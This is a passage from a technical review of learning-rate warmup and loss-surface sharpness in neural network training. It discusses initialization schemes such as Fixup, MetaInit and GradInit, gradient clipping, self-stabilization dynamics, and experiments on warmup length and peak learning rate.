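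In the worked example of the two-layer linear network, five steps at a learning rate of 1.5 raised the stability limit from 1 to about 13. Training could then continue at a rate of 3, although a run that started at 3 would have failed.

Gilmer and colleagues also multiplied every default starting weight by 1.5. This raised λ₀ further, and the network diverged at learning rates above 0.01. Warmup prevented this divergence too. In another run with a low learning rate, λ₁ rose during training, as in the progressive sharpening that Cohen and colleagues described.

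### Why the unnormalized network starts so sharp

A residual block computes x + F(x), where x is its input and F, the residual branch, is usually two convolutional layers. With Kaiming initialization, the branch output has about the same variance as x and is uncorrelated with it, so the variance doubles in every block. WideResNet 28-10 has 12 blocks, so the variance grows by a factor of 2^12 = 4,096. The gradients and the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian grow along with the signal.

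LeCun initialization slows this growth because it doesn't correct for the halving by each ReLU in the branch. After two layers, the branch output has a quarter of the input's variance, so each block multiplies the variance by 1.25, and 12 blocks multiply it by about 15. Scaling the weights by 1.5 multiplies the branch variance by 1.5⁴, or about 5, so each block multiplies the variance by 2.27, and 12 blocks multiply it by about 18,000. This rough estimate ignores the blocks where the network changes width, but it explains why a modest change in weight scale did so much damage.

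### Fixup

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, dealt with this growth by choosing the starting weights by hand. For blocks with two convolutional layers, the method has three rules:

1. Set the last layer of every residual branch, and the final classification layer, to zero.
2. Draw the other weights by Kaiming initialization, but divide those in the first layer of each branch by √L, where L is the number of blocks.
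3. Add a learnable multiplier to each branch and learnable constants (biases) before the layers, in place of the normalization layers.

At the start, every branch outputs zero, so each block passes its input along unchanged and the signal cannot grow.

Zhang and colleagues argued from the size of the gradients and updates, but the rules also determine the curvature. Consider a linear network with one unit per layer, whose output is

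f = w(1 + b₁a₁)(1 + b₂a₂)…(1 + b_L a_L)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two weights of block i, and w is the final layer. The input and the target are 1, and the loss is ½(f − 1)². With ten blocks and every weight equal to 1, the output is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The squared length of ∇f is then about 6.3 million, and the sharpness is at least that large. Under Fixup, w and every bᵢ are zero and every aᵢ is 1/√10. The only nonzero entries in the Hessian are 1 for w with itself and −1/√10 for w with each bᵢ, so the sharpness is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62.

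The sharpness is 1.62 at any depth, because the squares of the L entries are each 1/L and always add up to 1. Without the division by √L, the sharpness would be 3.7 for ten blocks and would grow roughly as √L. Zhang and colleagues used Fixup to train networks of up to 10,000 layers at a learning rate of 0.1.

### MetaInit

Fixup works only for the residual networks it was designed for. Dauphin and Schoenholz (2019), in *MetaInit*, set out to find good starting weights automatically for any architecture. They looked for regions where the gradient changes little over a step of gradient descent, and measured that change with the gradient quotient:

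GQ = (1/N) Σⱼ | (g − Hg)ⱼ / (gⱼ + ε) − 1 |

where g is the gradient, N is the number of weights and ε is a small constant that takes the sign of gⱼ. If ε is negligible, the quotient is the average of |(Hg)ⱼ/gⱼ|, the relative change in each weight's gradient after a step at a learning rate of 1.

For the two-weight Hessian [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the quotient depends on where training starts. At w = (1, 1), the gradient is (3, 3) and Hg is (9, 9), so the quotient is 3, which equals the sharpness. At (1, −1), the gradient points along the eigenvector with less curvature, and the quotient is 1. At (2, 0), the gradient is (4, 2) and Hg is (10, 8), so the ratios are 2.5 and 4. Their average, 3.25, is above the sharpness. A low quotient therefore means that the loss is flat along the gradient, but λ₁ can still be large because of curvature in other directions.

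The constant ε prevents the search from settling on weights so small that the gradient vanishes. If g and Hg are both far below ε, each fraction is close to zero and the quotient is close to 1, which is a poor score.

The search runs for 500 steps by default. At each step, the program feeds the network random noise with random labels, computes the quotient, and differentiates it with respect to the length of each weight matrix. It then raises or lowers each length using only the sign of that derivative, so that one huge derivative cannot disrupt the search. During the search, the weight matrices keep the directions they were drawn with, and the biases stay at zero.

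Dauphin and Schoenholz trained three networks without normalization on CIFAR-10, using an orthogonal starting scheme with and without MetaInit. The "plain" network is the WideResNet 28-10 without its shortcut connections:

| Network | Quotient before → after | Test error before → after | Test error with batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 28-10 | 1.00 → 0.54 | 90.0% → 3.7% | 6.0% |
| WideResNet 28-10 | 0.87 → 0.45 | 3.2% → 2.9% | 2.8% |
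| WideResNet 202-4 | 2.72 → 0.53 | 6.7% → 3.8% | 3.4% |

The plain network had a vanishing gradient and a quotient of exactly 1, and its 90% error is no better than random guessing among ten classes. The untuned WideResNet 28-10 trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the rate at which Gilmer and colleagues' default network diverged. One likely reason for the difference is its activation function, a version of Swish that initially multiplies its input by one half, so the residual branches begin much weaker.

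In the experiments by Gilmer and colleagues, MetaInit gave WideResNet 28-10 a very small λ₀, and the network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 without warmup. During training, λ₁ rose until it fluctuated around 2/η, the same level that the warmup run approached from above.

### GradInit

MetaInit needs third derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *GradInit*, reported that on CIFAR-10 with batches of 64 images it needed three graphics processors, where their own method needed one. GradInit also adjusts only the scale of each layer's starting weights, but it uses real training data and optimizes the result of the first training step directly. It looks for the scales that minimize

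L(w − ηd), subject to ‖g‖ ≤ γ

where g is the gradient at the scaled starting weights w, and d is the optimizer's step direction. For SGD, Zhu and colleagues set d = γg/‖g‖, so that the step always has length ηγ. The limit on the gradient norm matters because the search could otherwise lower the loss simply by making the gradient enormous.

At each iteration, if the gradient norm exceeds γ, the program adjusts the scales to reduce the norm. Otherwise, it adjusts them to reduce the loss after the step. It computes this loss on a batch that shares half its examples with the batch used for the gradient. When Zhu and colleagues used the same batch for both, one step could halve the loss on that batch while the loss on other batches exploded. When they used entirely different batches, the search sometimes stalled.

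A second-order approximation of the loss shows how this objective limits curvature. If h is the curvature along the gradient, the step changes the loss by about

−ηγ‖g‖ + ½η²γ²h

Zhu and colleagues used η = 0.1 and γ = 1 on CIFAR-10. With a gradient norm of 1, the step changes the loss by −0.1 + 0.005h, which is a decrease only if h is below 20, or 2/η. With a norm of 0.5, h must be below 10. GradInit therefore favors initializations that are stable along the gradient at the intended learning rate. Like MetaInit, it does not directly control the curvature in other directions.

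GradInit's search took 390 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on ImageNet, less than 1% of the training time. Gilmer and colleagues measured λ₁ while GradInit adjusted a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block. λ₁ fell sharply during the search and was well below the 2/η threshold when training began.

### Normalization layers

In the WideResNet, batch normalization lowered λ₀, and the normalized network gained nothing from warmup at the rates that Gilmer and colleagues tried. But normalization doesn't necessarily flatten the loss surface, because a batch normalization layer can also amplify gradients. The layer divides its inputs by their standard deviation, so the backward pass divides the gradients by the same number. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the gradients grow tenfold.

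Doubling the weights ahead of a normalization layer leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the normalization cancels the factor of two. It also halves the gradient with respect to those weights and reduces their second derivatives to a quarter. Larger starting weights therefore lower the curvature for these weights, whereas they usually raise it in an unnormalized network.

GradInit followed this pattern on a 110-layer residual network. It scaled up the weights of the convolutional layers when the network had batch normalization, and scaled down the weights of every layer when it didn't. In a 19-layer VGG network, Kaiming initialization gave 12.6% accuracy after the first epoch with batch normalization and 29.1% without it. GradInit raised the normalized network's first-epoch accuracy to 47.8% and its final accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1%, and cut the variance of its gradients by four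 orders of magnitude.

Gilmer and colleagues found that batch normalization raised λ₀ in one group of DenseNets, which they had made less stable by changing the stride of the pooling layers to 1. Some of the normalized networks diverged at lower learning rates than the unnormalized ones, and others went through a catapult. With warmup, though, the normalized networks trained at learning rates above 0.1, where the unnormalized ones diverged with or without warmup. Normalization helped later in training by lowering curvature at high learning rates, so λ₀ alone would have wrongly suggested that it reduced the largest usable learning rate.

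The position of the normalization layer also affects the largest usable learning rate. Gilmer and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet. The original block applies its last activation after adding the shortcut, while "preactivation" blocks place normalization and activation before the convolutions. The preactivation networks were sharper at initialization and diverged at learning rates above 0.5, while the original design trained at rates as high as 10.

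### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient g to a chosen value c. If the gradient is longer, the program multiplies it by c/‖g‖, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate for that step. Gradients tend to be long where the curvature is high, so clipping shortens the steps there.

For example, a quadratic loss with one weight x and curvature 100 has a stability limit of 0.02. At η = 0.1, each unclipped step multiplies x by −9, so training diverges. Clipping with c = 1 limits each step to 0.1. The weight then moves towards the minimum in steps of 0.1 and oscillates around it, staying within 0.1. In a real network, where the curvature can change, this bounded oscillation gives the weights time to reach a flatter region.

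Clipping gradients too hard slows training. Zhu and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet without normalization on CIFAR-10 and reported 93.97% accuracy with Kaiming initialization and clipping at 1, and 94.85% with GradInit and no clipping. Gilmer and colleagues found that gradient norms in the middle of training were around 5, so clipping at 1 had cut the effective learning rate to about a fifth. Clipping at 6 instead raised the Kaiming network to 94.65%. This shrank the gap from 0.88 points to 0.20, so most of GradInit's advantage came from the baseline's badly tuned clipping threshold.

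### Accuracy of the two approaches

Gilmer and colleagues compared their warmup and clipping runs with the published results of the initialization methods:

| Network without normalization | Initialization method | Warmup or clipping |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet 28-10, CIFAR-10 | MetaInit 97.1% | Warmup 97.2% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | GradInit 94.85% | Clipping at 6, 94.65% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Fixup 76.0%, MetaInit 76.0% | Warmup and clipping 76.2% |

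The difference for the WideResNet is ten images out of 10,000. For ResNet-50, Gilmer and colleagues also listed GradInit at 76.2%, but the table omits that result because Zhu and colleagues reported it for a network with batch normalization. The 76.0% for MetaInit comes from a network with Swish activations. With ReLU, MetaInit reached 75.4%, below the 75.7% obtained from the untuned starting weights. With Swish, the untuned network did not learn, so MetaInit helped most where the usual starting scale was wrong.

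The recipes differ, so the comparison is not a controlled test. The warmup run on ImageNet used a peak learning rate of 0.2, a 1,000-step warmup, clipping at 5 and dropout. Still, the comparison shows that a tuned schedule can match the specialized starting weights with no extra computation. MetaInit was also awkward to apply to ResNet-50, because Dauphin and Schoenholz needed batches of 4,096 examples to estimate the quotient and had to shrink the noise images to 32 × 32 pixels.

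Gilmer and colleagues tried to train a Transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers to translate English into German without layer normalization, which rescales each token's activations. With the default starting weights, the gradient norm was about 10²⁰, and the network did not train even with warmup. Dividing all the starting weights by four allowed it to train. Dividing each of 33 weight matrices by four shrinks their product by a factor of about 10²⁰, so a moderate change in scale can cancel a huge gradient. With the smaller weights, warmup and clipping, the network scored 27.10 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 27.01 for the version with layer normalization.

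Better starting weights can also make warmup unnecessary in a network that normally needs it. Zhu and colleagues trained the original Transformer design, with layer normalization after each shortcut, to translate German into English. They initialized it with GradInit and trained it using SGD with momentum, starting at a learning rate of 0.15 without warmup or gradient clipping, and it reached a BLEU score of 35.6. Earlier work had reported the same score for standard starting weights with warmup and an adaptive optimizer. Another initialization method, Admin, scored 33.7 with SGD and diverged at learning rates above 0.06.

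### How long a flatter start lasts

GradInit kept λ₁ lower for only a few steps. Gilmer and colleagues tracked λ₁ in two DenseNets, one that started from GradInit and one that used warmup and clipping. In the GradInit network, λ₁ began far below 2/η but rose quickly. After that, λ₁ was nearly identical in the two networks and hovered around 2/η.

The gradient quotient behaved the same way. MetaInit minimizes this quotient, so networks initialized with it started with much lower values than networks that used warmup. After 3,000 steps of SGD, however, the quotient depended almost entirely on the learning rate.

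These results suggest that better starting weights mainly help keep training stable during the first steps at a high learning rate. But Gilmer and colleagues tracked only the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and they note that initialization might have a lasting effect on the others. For example, it might raise the smaller eigenvalues relative to λ₁, which would speed up training along flat directions.

Kalra and Barkeshli's 2026 language-model experiments, in which a change in λ₀ mattered little after warmup, agree with this picture.

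### When λ₀ gives the wrong answer

Gilmer and colleagues found that image classifiers and Transformers trained successfully only when λ₁ fell to about 2/η or below during training. Networks further above this threshold at initialization were more likely to diverge, but some that started above it trained without warmup.

The opposite error, in which a network starts with curvature below 2/η and diverges anyway, is more troublesome for an engineer who relies on λ₀. This happened with a WideResNet initialized with MetaInit and with language-model Transformers that had layer normalization either before or after the main computation in each block, among others. The WideResNet's low starting curvature meant only that the first few steps would be stable, and its λ₁ rose quickly past 2/η before the run diverged around step 90.

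The methods that lower λ₀ may make this error more likely, because they choose starting weights where the loss is unusually flat and training can leave such a region within a few steps. The one-weight network that started at w = 0.5 is a small example.

The same problem occurs in architectures designed to have smooth losses at initialization. Gilmer and colleagues recommended tracking the curvature and gradient statistics through the early steps of SGD instead of measuring them once. Measuring λ₀ can indicate a bad initialization, but a short trial run at the intended learning rate is a better way to confirm that an initialization is good.

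### Curvature and large batches

High curvature also reduces the benefit of large batches. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but training needs fewer steps only if the learning rate can rise as well. Goyal and colleagues' linear scaling rule raises the rate in proportion to the batch size, so a large enough batch brings it to the limit that λ₁ sets.

Gilmer and colleagues trained three WideResNets: one with batch normalization, one without it, and one without it whose starting weights were 1.5 times the default. They tried batch sizes at every power of two from 16 to 4,096 and learning rates from 0.001 to 1. For each batch size, they recorded the best learning rate and the number of steps needed to reach 85% validation accuracy.

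With batch normalization, which gave the lowest curvature, the best learning rate rose almost in proportion to the batch size, and the number of steps fell almost in inverse proportion. Under perfect scaling, going from batches of 64 to 4,096 would cut the steps by a factor of 64. For the sharpest network, the best rate stayed near 0.003 at every batch size, and larger batches used far more computation while hardly reducing the number of steps.

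In the sharpest network, the best learning rate was almost always the highest one that did not diverge. Gilmer and colleagues suggested using this as a diagnostic. If the best rate is just below the rate at which training diverges, curvature is probably limiting training speed, and warmup or better initialization may help. If training gets worse at rates well below that point, something else is limiting it.

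### Can sharpness fall without instability?

Gilmer and colleagues argued that when the learning rate is just above 2/λ₁, training is unstable until the weights reach a flatter region. Iyer and colleagues objected, giving as a counterexample the Kaiming network, whose sharpness fell steeply at η = 2/110 even though it had started below the threshold.

The counterexample is sound and consistent with that account, which describes what happens when the learning rate is above the limit. It refutes the stronger claim that sharpness can fall only through instability. For warmup, the question is which of the two mechanisms lowers λ₁ in practice.

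In the two-layer linear network, the two mechanisms leave different traces. At a very low learning rate, the equations for the output f and the curvature λ keep the quantity

λ² − 4f²/n

constant, where n is the width. Suppose n = 10, λ₀ = 2, and training takes the output from 2 to a target of 1. The curvature then ends at √(4 − 0.4 × 3), or about 1.67. The size of this drop depends on the starting output and the target, and it is the same for every sufficiently low learning rate. Instability, in contrast, lowers the curvature until it is below 2/η, so the final value depends on the rate.

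The measurements of λ₁ during warmup fit the second pattern. λ₁ stayed near 2/η for much of warmup, falling at a pace set by the schedule, and this held for warmups of different lengths. A drop of fixed size would not follow the learning rate in this way. In Iyer and colleagues' own networks, λ₁ also ended up slightly above 2/η at each learning rate they tried, whatever had happened in the first steps.

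Their objection matters most for the start of warmup. At step 10 of a 1,000-step warmup to 0.1, the threshold is 2,000, so a network with λ₁ below 2,000 is stable, and any fall in its sharpness must come from the gentler mechanism. Instability would then have less sharpness to reduce later. The WideResNet experiments did not separate the two contributions, and Iyer and colleagues' evidence comes from small fully connected networks trained on 5,000 images, so the size of the gentler effect in a large residual network is still unknown.

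## Varying warmup length and peak rate separately

Gilmer and colleagues could not tell from their residual-network runs how much of warmup's benefit came from its length and how much from its peak learning rate. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) varied the two independently in experiments with SGD. They also tracked sharpness during warmup, both in networks where it tends to rise on its own and in networks where it tends to fall. Their explanation of what happens when the learning rate crosses the stability threshold builds on a pair of equations from *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022).

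### Self-stabilization in two equations

On a quadratic loss, crossing the threshold leads to divergence. Damian and colleagues added the next term of the approximation, the third derivative of the loss, which lets the sharpness change as the weights move. They measured the weights from a reference point where λ₁ is exactly 2/η and the loss has no slope along the sharpest direction. Two quantities then describe the motion:

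xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ) xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(s − r xₜ²/2)

Here x is the distance from the reference point along the sharpest direction, and y is the sharpness minus 2/η. The constant s is the rate of progressive sharpening, −∇L·∇λ₁, which is positive when moving down the loss also moves up the sharpness. The constant r is ‖∇λ₁‖², the squared slope of the sharpness. (Damian and colleagues write α and β for s and r.)

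The first equation is the quadratic model again, since putting λ = 2/η + y into the multiplier 1 − ηλ gives −(1 + ηy). The second contains the new effect, which resembles motion in a valley that widens in one direction. Weights that bounce between the valley's walls are also pushed towards the wide end, and the push grows with the size of the swing. A swing of size x adds (x²/2)∇λ₁ to the gradient, so each step of gradient descent lowers the sharpness by ηrx²/2.

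Take η = 0.1, so that the threshold is 20, with s = 5 and r = 1,000. The two forces on the sharpness balance when x² = 2s/r, which is a swing of 0.1. Starting at the threshold with a swing of 0.05, the equations give:

| Step | Size of swing | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 0.122 | 22.2 |
| 12 | 0.205 | 18.7 |
| 15 | 0.077 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 17.8 |

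The cycle has four steps:

1. **Approach.** While the swing is tiny, the sharpness climbs by about ηs = 0.5 per step until it reaches 20.
2. **Growth.** Above 20, each step flips the sign of x and makes it larger, so the loss rises.
3. **Sharpness reduction.** Once the swing exceeds 0.1, the sharpness falls, and it falls faster as the swing grows.
4. **Return.** With the sharpness below 20, the swing shrinks. By step 20 it has almost vanished, and the sharpness is climbing again.

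A smaller initial swing leads to a higher peak sharpness and a larger later swing, because the sharpness has more time to rise before the swing is large enough to stop it. If x starts at 0.01 instead of 0.05, the sharpness peaks at 25.0 and the swing reaches 0.40.

On average over these cycles, training makes progress in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent approximately minimizes the loss subject to the constraint λ₁ ≤ 2/η, assuming that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) proves that both progressive sharpening and self-stabilization occur in one small model, which removes the first assumption for that model.

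Damian and colleagues kept the learning rate constant. Warmup lowers the threshold, 2/η, so it raises y even if the sharpness does not change. At step t of a linear warmup from zero, the threshold falls by about 2/(ηt) per step. In a 1,000-step warmup to 0.1, it falls by 2 per step at step 100, when it is 200, and by only 0.02 per step at the end. Warmup therefore pushes training towards instability, as progressive sharpening does, but the push weakens with time.

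The equations describe small crossings of the threshold. Kalra and Barkeshli distinguish the critical rate, above which the loss starts to rise, from a higher maximum rate, above which the sharpness does not fall soon enough to keep training from diverging. In the two-layer linear network, the critical rate was 2/λ₀ and the maximum rate was 4/λ₀. Both rates change during training.

### Rising and falling sharpness

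To observe these cycles during warmup, Kalra and Barkeshli trained fully connected networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss and full-batch gradient descent. One network used μP, which gave it a flat start, with λ₀ of about 0.05. Another used standard parameterization and started much sharper, with λ₀ of about 50. They set the peak learning rate to 1/λ₀ for the μP network and 32/λ₀ for the standard one.

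At the μP network's peak learning rate, the stability threshold 2/η is 2λ₀, so the network would have been stable if its sharpness had stayed at its initial value λ₀. But the sharpness rose on its own while warmup lowered the threshold, and the two met in what Kalra and Barkeshli call a "head-on collision". The loss rose and the sharpness dropped, and then the sharpness climbed as the threshold fell until they met again. This cycle of small catapults repeated for the rest of warmup, keeping η ≈ 2/λ₁.

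For the standard network, the threshold at the peak rate is λ₀/16, so the sharpness had to fall at least sixteenfold. Some of that fall happened without instability. When the rate rose quickly enough, the falling threshold caught up with the falling sharpness (a "rear-end collision"), causing a catapult that reduced the sharpness much further. The rate then had to rise a good deal before the threshold reached the sharpness again, so this network had one or a few separate catapults instead of a continuous cycle.

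Simple arithmetic shows why the length of warmup matters so much for a sharp start. Suppose the sharpness stays at λ₀ until the first crossing:

| Warmup to 32/λ₀ | Step at which η = 2/λ₀ | Multiplier on the swing one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 64 steps | 4 | −1.5 |
| 1,024 steps | 64 | −1.03 |

With the short warmup, the swing grows by half at every step almost as soon as the learning rate crosses the threshold. With the long one, it grows by 3%, which leaves time for the sharpness to fall. In the actual 64-step run, training reached the threshold within the first ten steps, and the sharpness fell abruptly. Without warmup, the sharpness did not fall in time and training diverged. Longer warmups made the catapults later and smaller, because the sharpness had already fallen by the time the rate reached the threshold. In very long warmups, the sharpness can fall without instability, and the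 warmup's only role is to avoid disrupting that fall.

In the μP network, by contrast, a longer warmup gives the sharpness more time to rise, so training first crosses the threshold at a lower learning rate. Warmup then has to suppress more sharpness, but it does so gradually, and the loss fluctuates less.

These runs help address Iyer and colleagues' objection that sharpness can fall without instability. During warmup, sharpness falls both with and without instability, and the share of each depends on the starting weights and on how fast the rate rises. Instability causes all of the reduction when the starting point is flat, but little of it when the starting point is sharp and warmup is slow. The same network can also switch from one behavior to the other, because sharpness may begin to rise after a large fall and the continuous cycle then starts. Kalra and Barkeshli also found a rarer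 case in which sharpness stays nearly constant until instability lowers it. This occurs mainly in very wide networks, where the two-layer linear network also predicts little movement.

Momentum makes the cycles harder to see, because the loss can oscillate at small learning rates too. It also changes the threshold, which starts at the value without momentum, 2/λ₀, because the first update has no previous update to add, and later rises towards 2(1+β)/λ₁. With small batches, the later threshold is much lower.

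Noise causes a similar difficulty in SGD without momentum. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* separates oscillations caused by gradient noise, which occur even on flat parts of the loss surface, from those caused by overshooting a steep valley. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch tells them apart, because noise-driven oscillations then grow a little and settle, while curvature-driven ones set off a catapult. In the paper's experiments, these changes caused catapults only after the batch sharpness had reached 2/η. A jagged loss curve during warmup is therefore weak evidence that training has crossed the threshold.

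### Peak rate against warmup length

For the main experiment, Kalra and Barkeshli trained a WideResNet with 16 layers and four times the usual width on CIFAR-10, using SGD with batches of 128 images. Every run lasted 10⁵ steps, or about 256 passes through the data. The learning rate rose linearly from zero to its peak and then stayed there. They tried peak rates spaced by powers of two in units of 1/λ₀, increasing until training diverged, and combined each rate with a range of warmup lengths. They did this for μP and standard parameterization, each with the squared loss and with cross-entropy, and recorded each run's best test accuracy.

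Changing the warmup length at a fixed peak rate isolates the effect of length. In all four combinations, lengthening the warmup let the network train at higher peak rates. The divergence boundary moved more with standard parameterization than with μP, whose flat start already allows high rates, and more with the squared loss than with cross-entropy. The difference between the losses agrees with Haas and colleagues' finding that large outputs destabilize training with the squared loss but not with cross-entropy.

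Slightly inside the boundary, test accuracy depended mainly on the peak rate and hardly at all on how long the network had taken to reach it. Whether warmup improved the best accuracy depended on where the network started:

- With standard parameterization and the squared loss, a constant learning rate could not reach the best accuracy. Warmup made higher rates usable, and the higher rates gave better accuracy.
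- With μP and cross-entropy, a constant rate already reached the best accuracy. Warmup made still higher rates usable, but they did not improve the result.

Even in the μP case, warmup widened the range of learning rates that gave near-best accuracy, which makes tuning easier. It also moved runs away from the divergence boundary, and Kalra and Barkeshli attribute the small remaining gain from longer warmup to this margin. The best rates for SGD lay close to the boundary, so the best rate found with a short warmup is often one that a small change could make unstable.

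They found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and after adding momentum and cosine learning-rate decay. The conclusion about warmup length is better supported than the explanation of why high peak rates did best, because every run had the same number of steps, which favors high rates, as Lewkowycz and colleagues' tests showed.

The grids also show that λ₀ alone cannot predict the largest usable rate. With the same starting weights, and therefore the same λ₀, the largest usable peak rate changes with warmup length, so it is not a fixed multiple of 1/λ₀.

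### Finding the threshold with forward passes

If the purpose of warmup is to lower the sharpness, the steps before the rate reaches the threshold contribute little, at least when the sharpness is not falling on its own. Kalra and Barkeshli proposed starting at the critical rate, η_c, instead of zero, and found it with a search that needs no Hessian-vector products:

1. Compute the loss and the gradient at the starting weights.
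2. Try a step at some initial guess, and multiply the rate by a constant factor until the step raises the loss.
3. Bisect the interval between the last rate that lowered the loss and the first that raised it.
4. Stop when the step raises the loss by less than a chosen fraction δ.

Each trial takes one forward pass. In the two-weight quadratic example with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and starting weights (2, 0), the loss after one step is 4 − 20η + 28η². The search starts at η = 0.1 and doubles it to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, where the loss rises. Bisection then tries 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.725. At 0.725 the loss rises from 4 to 4.22, so with δ = 0.1 the search stops after eight trials.

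The exact crossing is at 20/28, or 0.714, which is above the stability limit of 0.667. This is because the search tests only the gradient direction, and part of the gradient lies along the flatter eigenvector. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, write the curvature in that direction as an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. Here that average is 2.8, the same as the second Rayleigh quotient in the power-iteration example, so the crossing is at 2/2.8. On a quadratic loss, the search therefore gives a rate at or above 2/λ₁, with equality only when the gradient lies along the sharpest direction.

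For warmup, this error is harmless unless it is large, since the aim is to trigger a mild catapult at the start. If the rate begins at η_c and rises with the same slope as before, it reaches the peak after T(1 − η_c/η_peak) steps. The search takes about ten forward passes, and one training step takes about as much computation as two. The net saving, in steps, is

T · η_c/η_peak − 5

The search shortens a 1,000-step warmup by 495 steps if the peak rate is twice the critical rate η_c, and by 120 steps if the peak is eight times η_c. In the 64-step warmup to 32/λ₀, with η_c = 2/λ₀, the search takes one step more than it saves. When the peak rate is below η_c, training is stable at the start without warmup, and almost the whole period is saved. For WideResNets with peak rates above η_c, Kalra and Barkeshli calculated savings of up to half the warmup, shrinking towards the divergence boundary,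 where long warmup is needed most.

The search failed for Transformers trained with SGD because they showed no catapult at initialization, so there was no threshold to find. Kalra and Barkeshli do not explain why, but a plausible cause is that a standard Transformer starts with a small output, in a flat region of the loss. For such cases they suggest starting at a fixed fraction of the peak rate, such as a tenth.

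They also sketched a version of warmup with no preset length. The program finds the critical rate, trains just above it until the loss falls below its earlier value, and repeats this until the rate reaches the peak. This schedule also reached high learning rates in a fully connected network trained on all of CIFAR-10 with batches of 512. The engineer has to choose how large each catapult may be instead of choosing a warmup length.

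R and Frochte (2026), in *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking*, tested how well such forward-pass readings track the sharpness. Their probe starts with a step of 1 and halves it until the loss falls by a set fraction of what the slope predicts. On three image datasets, the logarithm of the accepted step correlated at −0.91 to −0.95 with the logarithm of λ₁ over training. Part of this correlation comes from both quantities drifting over a run, and it weakened to between −0.60 and −0.70 when the trend was removed. The probe therefore follows slow changes in sharpness better than quick ones.

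Their results also show that a measurement taken at the start of training can quickly become outdated. When they trained GPT-2, a Transformer language model, with Adam, the curvature along the update rose substantially in the first five steps, so a learning-rate limit based on the starting weights alone was too high. They repeated the probe nine times during the first 50 steps and kept the lowest reading. This prevented divergence in their GPT-2 runs and added about 1% to the computation.

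### Longer warmups in language models

Kalra and Barkeshli note that they used small models and datasets and left larger settings to later work. Their Transformers trained on WikiText-2, which has about two million words from Wikipedia. Their 2026 language-model experiments qualify the finding that μP gains little from warmup. With AdamW, training was unstable when warmup took 1–5% of the run, even under μP, and the best learning rate carried over from small models to large ones only with longer warmup.

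A more direct challenge concerns the finding that warmup length hardly matters at a given peak rate. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained language models with a linear warmup followed by a constant rate, as in the WideResNet grids, and measured the validation loss at up to 128,000 steps. These were their best runs:

| Weights | Peak rate | Warmup steps | Share of run | Loss |
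|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.004 | 30,000 | 23.4% | 3.404 |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 50,000 | 39.1% | 3.246 |
| 350 million | 0.004 | 40,000 | 31.3% | 2.983 |

Some of these results support the grids. The shortest warmup that avoided failure was longer for higher peak rates, larger models and smaller batches. But the warmup that gave the lowest loss was often far longer than that. At high peak rates, a run with a longer warmup could be behind a run with a shorter one when both warmups had ended, then overtake it later. At low peak rates, little or no warmup was enough, and the best length hardly changed as training went on.

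The effect is modest. At the same peak rate, a warmup of about 1,000 steps gave a loss 0.014 higher than the best tested length, averaged over training lengths of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. Going from 60 to 100 million weights lowered the best loss by 0.158, about eleven times as much. A loss difference as small as 0.014 could easily look marginal in a grid of test accuracies, so the two studies disagree less about the measurements than about whether the remaining effect is worth tuning for. Warmup length does affect the choice of learning rate, however. When Topollai and Choromanska capped warmup at 1,000 steps, rates that were competitive when warmup was long looked poor or failed altogether.

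They explain the benefit with a quadratic loss whose curvature never changes, so lower sharpness cannot be the cause in their model. Suppose ηh = 1.9 at the peak rate along a direction with curvature h. Each step multiplies the error by −0.9, so the error shrinks slowly. During warmup, ηh rises from 0 to 1.9, passing near 1, where a single step removes almost all the error. Averaged over the warmup, the logarithm of the loss along this direction falls by 2.1 per step, compared with 0.21 per step at the peak rate. Along flat directions, warmup steps are only about half as effective as steps at the peak rate, so the best warmup length balances faster progress along sharp directions against slower progress along flat ones.

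For the two-weight Hessian with eigenvalues 3 and 1, the formula for long runs gives a best warmup length of zero at peak rates below 0.5. The best warmup is about 31% of the run at a peak rate of 0.55 and about 49% at 0.6. The best constant rate for this loss is also 0.5, and by the same formula, using it without warmup reduces the loss slightly faster than either schedule with warmup. The model thus explains why a high peak rate calls for a long warmup, but in this example it gives no reason to use a high rate.

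In the quadratic model, warmup to a peak rate above the stability limit only postpones divergence. At 1.5 times the limit, warmup would have to take up 56% of the run for the error along the sharpest direction to end no larger than it began. Real networks train at many times 2/λ₀ after much shorter warmups, so explaining the higher divergence boundary still requires the fall in sharpness that Kalra and Barkeshli measured.

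## Curvature that falls with the loss: a theory of warmup

Kalra and Barkeshli measured sharpness falling on its own at the start of some runs. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, link this fall to the loss. They argue that curvature can be high when the loss is high, and that its upper limit falls as training lowers the loss. The largest safe learning rate then grows during early training, so a schedule that follows it is a warmup.

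### A ceiling on curvature that moves with the loss

Optimization theory usually assumes that the spectral norm of the Hessian stays below one constant everywhere. Under that assumption the safe learning rate never changes, so there is no reason to warm up. Alimisis and colleagues let the ceiling vary with the loss:

‖H(w)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(L(w) − L\*)

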